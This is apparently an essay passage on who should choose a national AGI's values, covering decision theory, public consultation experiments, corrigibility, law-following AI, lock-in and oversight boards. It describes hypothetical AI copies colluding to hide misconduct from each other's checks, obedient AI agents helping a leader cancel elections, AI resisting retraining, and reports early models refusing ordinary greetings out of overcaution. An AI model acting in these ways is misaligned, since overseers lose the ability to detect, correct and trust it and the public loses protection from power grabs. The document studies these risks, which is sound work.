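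Few people will meet such a predictor, but an AI system might, because anyone who copies its weights can run the copy and see what it does. Suppose the programme has two copies of its system check each other's work for misconduct, and rewards each copy for reporting the other. A causal reasoner treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed, so it reports what it finds to get the reward. An evidential reasoner might notice that the other copy thinks exactly as it does, so if it keeps quiet, the other almost certainly will too, and both will escape detection. The programme might therefore prefer a causal reasoner for this job.

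The choice of decision theory also affects deterrence. A foreign government that had stolen the weights could test whether the system would recommend retaliating after a cyberattack. If retaliation would hurt both countries and repair nothing, a system following causal or evidential decision theory would normally advise against it. Knowing this, the foreign government could attack without fear of retaliation. Under functional decision theory, a newer and more disputed approach, an agent chooses as if it were settling what every copy and accurate prediction of itself will do. A system that reasoned this way might recommend retaliating, which could deter the attack. But if deterrence failed, retaliating would escalate the conflict for no benefit.

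Even if nobody in the programme had heard of Newcomb's problem, the system they trained would still behave in some particular way in these situations. A decision theorist could at least have that behaviour tested beforehand. But she couldn't report what decision theorists recommend, because they disagree.

### How much risk to take

Suppose a system could take a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling everything good in the country and a 49% chance of destroying it all. If it maximised the expected amount of good, it would accept, because the average result is 2% better than refusing. It would accept every repeat of the gamble for the same reason, and after ten gambles the chance that anything good was left would be about 0.1%.

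A designer can follow expected utility theory without building such a system. She could make utility rise more and more slowly as things improve, and the system would turn the gamble down. The maximin rule, at the other extreme, judges each option by its worst possible outcome. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know what position they would have in society would choose its basic arrangements this way. Harsanyi imagined people in a similar state of ignorance and, assuming ordinary decision theory, concluded that they would want the highest average utility. A system that applied maximin to everything would be nearly useless, since it would reject a pill that cured thousands of people's headaches if the pill had any chance of killing one of them.

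Developers can already build caution into training. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model give a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. They trained another to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

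That experiment had a clear measure of success, but there is no similar measure for how large a risk of disaster a country should accept for a cure for cancer. The people who would benefit from the cure also may not be those who would bear the risk.

### Whether a decision theorist would be enough

A decision theorist would be worth hiring. She might be the only person on the staff who would notice that a routine step in preparing the data had reversed a vote, or that the director had asked for a combination of guarantees that no rule can provide. Her proofs would also be easier for outsiders to check than an ethnographer's notes.

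But the choice of what to prove involves values too. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments". When he presented the theorem to economists in December 1948, David McCord Wright objected that he had left freedom off his list. Sen gave this objection some support in 1970, when he proved that two of Arrow's conditions, that the method work for all individual rankings and that it respect unanimous preferences, conflict with giving each person even a small private sphere in which their own preference decides.

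Sen's result is a reason to ask whether a question needs a collective answer. If the system can be blunt with users who like bluntness and tactful with the rest, no vote is needed. Varying the system's behavior by user won't work for a rule about whether it obeys the courts, because that rule has to be the same for everybody.

The theorist also works with the options she is given. No known rule for counting the 100 ballots would reveal another option, such as having the hospital ask each patient on admission how much they want to know. An ethnographer on the ward might think of that, and it could be better than A, B or C.

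Finally, somebody has to decide who the 100 voters are. Under majority rule, A beats B by 55 to 45. If the programme serves an alliance and adds 20 people from a partner country, all of whom rank B first, B wins by 65 to 55. The programme might also give extra weight to people who are dying, since the rule is about them. A decision theorist can calculate how each change would affect the result, but her theorems take a list of people as given, so she can't use them to decide who should be on it.

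## Can the public be asked?

A programme could avoid choosing the voters itself by asking a random sample of the public. An ordinary opinion poll would give it little useful guidance. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls on AI regulation provide "only broad indicators" of how people judge particular proposals. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have tried asking people to do more, such as write principles, compare a model's answers or look for common ground.

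### First attempts

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because pilot runs without this filter had produced confused answers. Participants had to vote on about 30 existing statements before adding their own. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

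The organisers wanted principles that people of different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement's score was the share who agreed with it in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. A statement that 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.49, below the cut-off of 0.723, even though about 81% of all participants agreed with it. The organisers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

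Anthropic then trained two small models with a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, a grading model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle, and training makes the system more likely to give answers like the ones picked. One model was trained on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's, with everything else the same.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on people with disabilities. The models did equally well at language and maths, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine kinds of social stereotype tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model matched the answers of Americans of every political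 leaning slightly less closely than the other model did, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. Participants seem to have preferred a chatbot that didn't express political views to one that shared theirs.

Anthropic had the final say. It added one principle from the exercise, about respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its 2024 models, according to its paper *The Claude 3 Model Family*. Most of the constitution's other principles had not changed since May 2023.

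The organisers also made many smaller decisions. They deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do it. An AI agent with an email account could report it, so that statement might be one of the most important on the list today. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, reports that early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology. The engineers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training. That changed the models' behaviour a good deal, and nobody had asked the public about it.

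In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman complain that such exercises find agreement on arbitrary comments, such as "The AI should be fun". They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and had a chatbot interview them about three divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what mattered in responding to her and wrote each person's answer on a card. One card was about whether the AI can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was about whether it can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

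Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph, which ranks values by how wise people think they are. They did not train a model on the graph, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the result. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highly, although nobody had named these women as experts.

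Those figures are striking for a subject like abortion, but people may judge a graph more generously when no system is going to follow it. Klingefjord and colleagues also say their method is not best suited to power struggles in which one side must lose. An AGI programme would face some of these, such as whether the system obeys the president or a court when they disagree.

A larger experiment tested whether an AI could help people deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues put 5,734 participants into small groups. One round used a representative British sample. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the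 winners. The members ranked these, criticised the top-ranked one and ranked revised versions. The researchers called the system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterward. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the experiment, adds that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinion in proportion, while the revised ones gave the minority more weight than its share. Members had the final say over their group's statement, but no law or AI specification depended on it.

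Each question took only about 15 minutes, and members wrote to the machine instead of talking to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, which this procedure largely leaves out. Members' views might have moved closer together because they understood each other better, or because they had all read the same well-written paragraph.

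### Checking a specification that already exists

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the company's finished Model Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of between 5 and 20 requests on subjective matters and explained the rankings, without reading the Spec.

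An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty and fairness, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That figure depends on how one model interpreted the Spec, and in another study AI judges agreed only moderately about what the Spec requires. OpenAI also acknowledges that its model had already learned from human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's.

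OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated process to turn the disagreements into amendments. The automated process missed that people would want a model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. OpenAI changed the Spec's text but did not train a model to test the changes. Its internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They did not ask the participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant.

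OpenAI said it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher up in the Spec, where its authority overrides its customers' wishes. In a national programme, a rule about obeying the courts would be near the top.

### More countries, and more time

The Collective Intelligence Project runs a series of surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants also vote on each other's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and the organisers say it is not a nationally representative poll. Companies have also begun to consult the public together. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents that involved several companies.

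Other organisers have asked far fewer people and given them much longer. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends, or about 25 hours each, considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Unlike most of the earlier participants, they had time to hear about topics such as accuracy, bias and the environmental impact of data centres.

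International public participation exercises with any authority are still mostly proposals. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* called for a commitment to build public participation into AI governance before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. At the end of July, the campaign for such a commitment, Citizens' Track on AI, was publishing recommendations for the next dialogue.

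*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, goes further by proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals will slow down only if a witness they all believe can assure them that the others are slowing down too, and that evaluators engaged by the companies are not such a witness. A national programme might find this hard to accept, because the assembly would include citizens of the rival country.

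### Where agreement runs out

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can produce usable principles. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, and it was no less capable than the one trained on the company's. But people in other countries might have written different principles, and Huang and colleagues say their American constitution is unlikely to reflect the views of other publics.

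*Recursive Public*, a project that engaged over 1,000 people, suggests that public agreement depends heavily on the subject. When participants discussed global priorities for AI, at least 70% agreed on 307 of 389 statements. When a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but an alliance could easily find that people agree on its broad goals and very little else.

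The search for consensus also hides disagreement. Participants in Anthropic's exercise proposed both that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The organisers dropped both statements because the two groups disagreed about them. The finished constitution therefore left out the question that divided people most clearly, but the model still had to respond when it came up. Huang and colleagues admit that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

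It is also unclear how closely a model follows the principles it learns. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The public's model tended to agree with its own principles when the researchers showed them to it, but a model might endorse a rule and still break it, as people often do. None of these experiments tested the principles in a system with real power, such as one that runs a ministry's payments or directs cyber defence.

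### Consultation without power

A sponsor can use a consultation to look democratic while keeping every decision for itself. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* finds that public participation often has little impact because it is disconnected from decision-making, and that governments may damage trust by not telling people what came of it. The AI exercises have some of this problem. Anthropic took one principle from a thousand people. It later published a much longer constitution, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with it.

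No sponsor has yet had to accept an answer that would go strongly against its interests. People helping to pick rules for a chatbot cannot easily reply that the company should not build the next one. The director of a national programme could similarly ask the public about tone and fairness, accept every answer, and never ask who can shut the system down.

One reply is that advisers can have a lot of influence. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American officials consulted patients, doctors and the public about who should get donated kidneys. Critics had asked whether the old system was unfair to the elderly. The new formula weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. But the process took 20 years, too long for a programme in a hurry. Researchers have since found that two weeks and about $10,000 are enough for more than 1,500 Americans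 to help write guidelines for AI assistants on a subject such as war, so lack of time is a weak reason not to consult the public.

A sponsor can also have good reasons to refuse what the public asks for. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a huge scale. The participants had not had to think about this, because they ranked responses to one request at a time. The programme could promise in advance to explain every refusal in public. Anthropic published the statements, votes and code from its exercise, so anybody can check what it left out.

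### Minorities and elected representatives

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' approval partly answers this, because a large group cannot pass a statement that the other strongly rejects. But the software found only two groups, and a small minority within them would still be outvoted. If 2% of participants were deaf and all of them opposed a rule that everybody else liked, they would lower a group's approval by a few points and the rule would pass.

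The Habermas Machine's designers could change its voting rule to give minorities more weight. That would help only if the system predicted minority members' preferences accurately, and language models may do this less well for people who write in non-standard English. No voting rule can meet every reasonable demand, so a programme might do better to exempt a few protections from any vote, as constitutions do.

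Another objection is that democracies already ask the public through elections, and members of Congress answer to their voters. Nobody voted for the 1,002 people a survey company recruited, and voters can't remove them if their rules turn out badly. This seems a strong reason not to let a sample make the final decision, but a much weaker reason not to ask for its advice. People elect a senator for her views on taxes, crime and dozens of other things, so her victory is little evidence of what they think an AI should tell a dying patient. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 36.6% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.

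*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that the First Amendment also limits how far American elected bodies can regulate the contents of the documents that encode a company's model's values. This obstacle would probably be smaller in a government programme, since a government writing its own specification is not telling a private company what to say. Congress could vote on that specification after reading an assembly's recommendations. Snohomish County's officials did something similar on a small scale when they invited residents to help decide how the county should use AI.

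### Asking about secret uses

Most of what a national AGI did might not be secret. Officials could ask the public about cases involving home-schooling parents or dying patients as openly as a company can. But they might apply the answers only to a public version of the system. *Claude's constitution* covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models, and says that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. A national programme could train its classified system on different principles, and the people it had consulted would not know.

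Officials could ask about secret uses in general terms. Participants could sensibly answer whether the system should ever build profiles of people whom nobody suspects of a crime, without learning that an agency wanted to track visitors to a particular embassy. However, Huang and colleagues point out that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Here, only officials with clearance would apply it. Someone who approved of monitoring hostile agents might never find out that officials had classified her church's charity as one.

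The programme could also let a few ordinary people see the real cases. American courts offer a partial precedent, since they can show classified evidence to jurors without vetting them. Forty residents could spend three weekends on the programme's plans, in a process much like Snohomish County's. But a director who saw every additional person as a possible leak would want to vet them. Vetting might exclude people with foreign relatives or money troubles, who may have particular reasons to worry about surveillance. Those who remained could not tell their neighbours what they had recommended or whether the director had taken any notice.

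AI agents might take the public's place in deliberations. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested agents that each deliberate on behalf of one person, and suggests using them for policies that depend on information governments cannot readily share. In a study with 746 people, participants preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

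An agent had more influence if its instructions told it to be wordier or less cooperative, so a programme would have to decide what instructions to allow. The people an agent represented could not read a classified transcript to see whether it had argued for them or given in. The agents would probably also run on the programme's own model, so any bias in that model could affect a debate about what values the model should have.

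People can decide who should approve exceptions without knowing what the exceptions are. Somebody who knows nothing about a planned cyberattack can still say whether a judge should have to agree before the system departs from its published rules. But the judge can do nothing unless someone inside the programme notices and reports that the director has made an exception.

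## Can the decision be put off until after AGI is built?

A programme that cannot settle whose values to use might try to settle as little as possible before it builds AGI. People would choose the system's values later, with AI to help them think and perhaps no race to hurry them. This is attractive because a hasty choice could be hard to undo. But somebody would be running the most powerful system in the country in the meantime. Anyone who proposes waiting therefore has to explain who that would be and what would stop them from making a temporary arrangement permanent.

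### A system that only follows instructions

The simplest plan is to build an AGI that has only intent alignment and lets its principals correct it, retrain it or switch it off, which researchers call corrigibility. If the engineers have made a mistake, they can fix it, whereas a system acting on its own idea of the good might resist. People also generally assume that intent alignment is easier than value alignment, according to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), though the paper stresses that nobody can yet achieve intent alignment reliably.

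Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly suggests in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the first AGI be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs that people give it. One of those jobs would be to end the immediate danger, presumably by stopping anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Larger questions could wait for a second system.

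Less of the decision can be put off than it seems. The system will have to answer the dying woman in the hospital before the decision is made, and it cannot follow both her instructions and her son's. The programme must at least rank those who can instruct the system, and whoever it ranks first will decide most of what it left open.

The ranking matters more for an obedient AGI than for most tools. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares a fully obedient AI to a hammer, which is an extension of its owner's will. But unlike a hammer, an AGI could replace the people a government depends on. A president who wants to postpone an election needs the help of officials, police and soldiers, and may be blocked if enough of them refuse. If obedient AI agents do those jobs, whether the election takes place depends on who is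 president.

O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". They add that ordinary workers also restrain a would-be dictator, because a coup is worth less if people stop working. That restraint also weakens once AI does most of the work.

Corrigibility doesn't solve this problem, because accepting correction protects people from the engineers' mistakes but not from the person with the authority to make corrections. The engineers could train the system to obey the courts, but if it always lets the programme's director retrain it, he could remove that training.

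### How a temporary ruler could stay

Past rulers who tried to control the long-term future mostly failed. They died, their successors wanted different things, rivals conquered them, or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AGI could remove most of these obstacles.

MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then have every police and military machine defer to that AGI. It would keep copies of the weights in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check whether they had drifted. He compares consulting the original to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask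 what they meant. A government could use the same method within one country.

A government would not need all of this at the start. If it could secure its power for ten years, it could use that time to find a way to stay for another 20, and then use those 20 to find a way to stay for 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could happen without anyone planning to rule forever. At each stage, the government's leaders could sincerely believe that handing over power would be reckless because a worse group might replace them. They might also have good reasons for measures that happened to keep them in power, such as surveillance to catch people making biological weapons.

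MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. His argument assumes that AGI will bring very rapid technological progress and that engineers will be able to make a system keep its goals for as long as they like. But the people running a programme could doubt that a constitution would last a thousand years and still worry about the first ten, because a government that wanted to stay in power for a decade might need little more than an obedient system.

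### Asking what people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to have the AI work out what to do from everybody's wishes, so that its principal doesn't choose. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

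Yudkowsky would have a superintelligence help humanity in a similar way. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act only where those predicted wishes agreed. In judging agreement, it would consider how strong and settled the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

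If people did not converge on some subject, the system would leave it alone. In Arbital's example, an AI finds that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but that people would disagree about pizza toppings, so it protects them from being turned into paperclips and lets them order their own pizzas. If the system found no agreement on anything, Yudkowsky would have it stop safely while its designers reconsidered their method. He warns them against trying a dozen methods until one seems to work, because that one would probably just be the first whose flaws they could not see.

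Leaving people alone works well for personal choices like what pizza to eat. If a system meant to be neutral did the same on abortion, the existing law would stay in force, and one side would get what it wanted.

Yudkowsky would give equal weight to every living person. The dead, animals and people not yet born would count only through living people who cared about them, or who would if they knew more. He proposes this mainly to avoid a fight. If the engineers counted only themselves or their own country, everyone else would have reason to oppose them. "Everyone now alive" is a simple group that people in different countries might accept.

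A commenter on the Arbital page replies that other groups are just as easy to defend. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project would need. This problem would be acute for a national programme. Americans are about 4% of the people alive, so Congress would be paying for a machine that gave about 96% of the weight to people who aren't American.

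The engineers would keep a good deal of power even if everyone's wishes were weighted equally, because they would define what it means to extrapolate someone's wishes. Yudkowsky concedes this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hopes the system would improve on their definition by working out which definition people would prefer, but it would use the engineers' definition to do so.

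Somebody also has to decide whether to trust the result. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so they might have vetoed that future if they could. But if nobody looks at the result, a programming error could go unnoticed until it is too late. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome and could answer only yes or no.

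He later proposed a more elaborate check, in case most people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial minds as slaves. The system would predict whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, find humanity's choice too horrible to allow. If so, it would calculate again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the system would shut down. This precaution is sensible if the contributors are kind and wise, but in a national programme they might be the defence department and its contractors, who would hold a veto over the rest of humanity.

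Yudkowsky considers all this far too difficult for a first system, so the programme would start with a Task AGI. This creates an even larger and earlier obstacle, because whoever controlled the Task AGI would have to hand control to a second machine that might overrule them. He suggests agreeing on commitments and checks in advance, but gives no design for any that could bind someone who already had an obedient AGI.

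### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that people do the reflecting themselves, in a "long reflection." Writing for Forethought, MacAskill describes this as a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be. He now treats it as one version of what he calls viatopia, a state in which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future but does not yet know what that future looks like.

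A long reflection would need a caretaker to keep the world safe for decades. The caretaker would probably have to stop people everywhere from developing new weapons and reckless AI systems, which would take more power than any government has now. *Why viatopia is important* describes one of MacAskill's ideas for delaying major decisions, which is to keep extending a global constitutional convention as people realise there is more to consider. Each extension would also keep the caretaker in office. Even if the delegates had excellent reasons for wanting another ten years, a caretaker who never meant to leave could give the same reasons.

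It is also unclear whether people would agree at the end. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would, even if everyone had superintelligent advisers. They think people agree about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of them, someone who valued pleasure above all would start building a very different world from someone who wanted people to get whatever they preferred.

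Better advice might not resolve people's disagreements. It could correct their factual mistakes, but they might choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they disliked. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that years of ethical study would convince him to spend the money on strangers, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this problem whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusion.

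Some readers of their drafts thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was good and doing it. MacAskill thinks dictators are especially unlikely to reflect well, because they would never have to justify themselves to anyone or hear an opposing argument. People who seize that much power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

Nobody can test these predictions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach something near the best possible future, when even a small disagreement about which experiences matter could make the outcome much worse. A programme could need much less agreement, for example that its system should never help anyone cancel an election. Yudkowsky's proposal also needs only partial agreement.

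They put more hope in compromise. If one group wanted a comfortable version of ordinary life and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. But this works only if both groups still have bargaining power when the decision is made. A principal who had used the delay to take control of everything would have no need to compromise.

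### Obeying the law in the meantime

O'Keefe and colleagues would limit what the principal can do while people are still deciding. Their "law-following AI" is loyal to its principals but refuses to break important laws for them, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It could refuse to help a governor postpone an election if the law fixed the date. They think the law has more legitimacy than values a developer picks, because elected legislators make much of it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. They don't claim that it is a complete guide to right and wrong.

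To explain why existing penalties would not be enough, they imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, he might get nothing, because the relevant statute allows suits only against a "person", the state may be immune, and the pharmacist did not know the note was fake.

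They would therefore keep AI agents out of such jobs unless the agents demonstrably follow the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), by two of them, argues that officials should check this before giving an agent government power, including whether it obeys the law when told to break it. They would also impose legal duties on the agents without making them full legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of Spain's "entities without legal personality".

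Under this plan, legislatures and courts would decide what the system must refuse during the waiting period. They already exist, and voters can replace the legislators, which is a considerable advantage over a director or a caretaker. But that advantage depends on who tells the system what the law means.

If the system relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court. The president can issue interpretations of these rules that bind his officials, usually through lawyers at the Department of Justice. If the system had to accept those interpretations, he could get around the restriction by having his lawyers declare an order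 lawful. If it could reject them, a machine would be overruling an elected president on a point of law, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution permits a statute that requires this.

Judges could also become too powerful. If one district judge could change how every such system read a law, a single eccentric ruling would take effect across the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

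Some of the choices involved have no settled legal answer. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether the system should follow a statute's text or its purpose. They also note that legislators may have written some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them every time. A system that always obeyed could make those rules much harsher than anybody intended.

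The law also doesn't forbid everything people fear. It may let an interior minister ban a march, and a government with a compliant legislature might lawfully extend its own term. A law-following AI would have no grounds to refuse to help either of them.

Requiring the system to obey the law also conflicts with corrigibility. A system that accepts every correction will respect the law only as long as the director wants it to. But if it resists retraining, it will also resist when it has misread the law and the engineers are right to correct it, which is what safety researchers fear. A possible compromise is a system that refuses to help with unlawful work, including its own retraining, but never resists people who switch it off or retrain it themselves. The director would then need human engineers to do that work, and they could refuse.

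### Is the question moot?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks all of this is a distraction for now. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can put any particular goals into a superintelligence, so it makes no difference whose goals are chosen. It calls superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", because whoever built one would not control it and it would kill everyone. On this view, hardly anyone wants to die, so governments can agree to ban superintelligence without settling any moral dispute.

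If people could one day choose a superintelligence's goals, the institute would still favour extrapolating the wishes of all living humans. But it warns world leaders against discussing what to do with a superintelligence before they have dealt with the danger. Treating superintelligence as a prize encourages countries to race for it.

One reply is that developers already give AI systems written instructions about how to behave, and the systems partly follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that leading companies tell their agents to obey the law. Control is far from complete, since models still break some of the firm rules in their specifications. This evidence also doesn't refute the institute, whose claim is about machines much cleverer than the people testing them. Methods that partly work on a chatbot may fail completely on such machines. But a programme could build an AGI that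 fell well short of superintelligence and still use it to run prisons, advise ministers and plan military operations. Whoever wrote its specification would have great power, even if the institute is right about superintelligence.

Early institutions may also outlast the conditions that produced them. MacAskill notes that the framers of the US Constitution entrenched liberal values that have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If American institutions shape the first AGI, those values could last far longer. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects the view that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority for the long-term future, partly because values, institutions and the distribution of power could also become locked in.

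Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should still prioritize a halt. A halt also compares well with the other ways of waiting, since no one would have a superintelligence to help them stay in power. But governments would have to police it, and somebody would have to decide when it was safe to end it. Meanwhile, the AI systems already in use would keep following specifications that a few companies wrote.

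The institute's warning about prizes applies to any plan that leaves the choice of values to whoever wins, because each country then has a reason to hurry, if only to stop the others from choosing. Yudkowsky saw this in 2004, and one of his reasons for counting everybody was to give people less to fight over. Governments would have to agree to such an arrangement while they were still unsure who would win, because afterwards the winner would have little reason to accept it.

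## How could one programme keep the decision out of a few hands?

Limits on a single programme would be easiest to impose before it had built anything. Congress controls its funding and could attach conditions to it.

Suppose the programme's specification requires the national AGI system to refuse to build profiles of people nobody suspects of a crime. Then somebody bombs a federal office, and the programme's director orders his staff to remove that restriction for anyone who has attended a demonstration outside a government building. The system would combine bought location records, donations and social media posts into a page on each of perhaps two million people. The director's lawyers think this is legal, and he believes it will help catch the bomber.

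### Overseers with real powers

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised project. The most important is a civilian board to which Congress would give binding authority over training larger models and using them inside the programme. She bases it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to answer that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI board could block training or internal use. The AGI board's technical experts would also have votes, unlike the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945.

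Before each major step, the staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the model was safe enough to let them continue. If a supermajority meant two-thirds of five members, any two could stop the work.

But the board would probably have no grounds to stop the director's order. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge only technical safety, as far as possible, partly so that it does not become too powerful itself. A surveillance tool that works reliably and stays under human control could pass every safety test. She leaves the danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her proposal. The board might at least hear about the order, because it would have to approve giving a model access to new data.

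Some of her other features would help an objecting engineer more. The engineer could use a dissent channel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a surrogate argues the case so that the objector stays anonymous. Three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would have to rule on the objection, and the engineer could appeal. A panel like this would have had to answer Szilard's petition, which instead ended up in a secret file.

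Overseers would also get the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. They could then ask the engineers what had changed instead of relying on a director's summary. A special inspector general with technical expertise could audit the programme. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish the reports within 60 days, except for anything that would threaten national security.

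All of this depends on the overseers keeping their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and, that June, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the other model for Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board. Congress could protect overseers from dismissal by law, but presidents dispute its power to do so.

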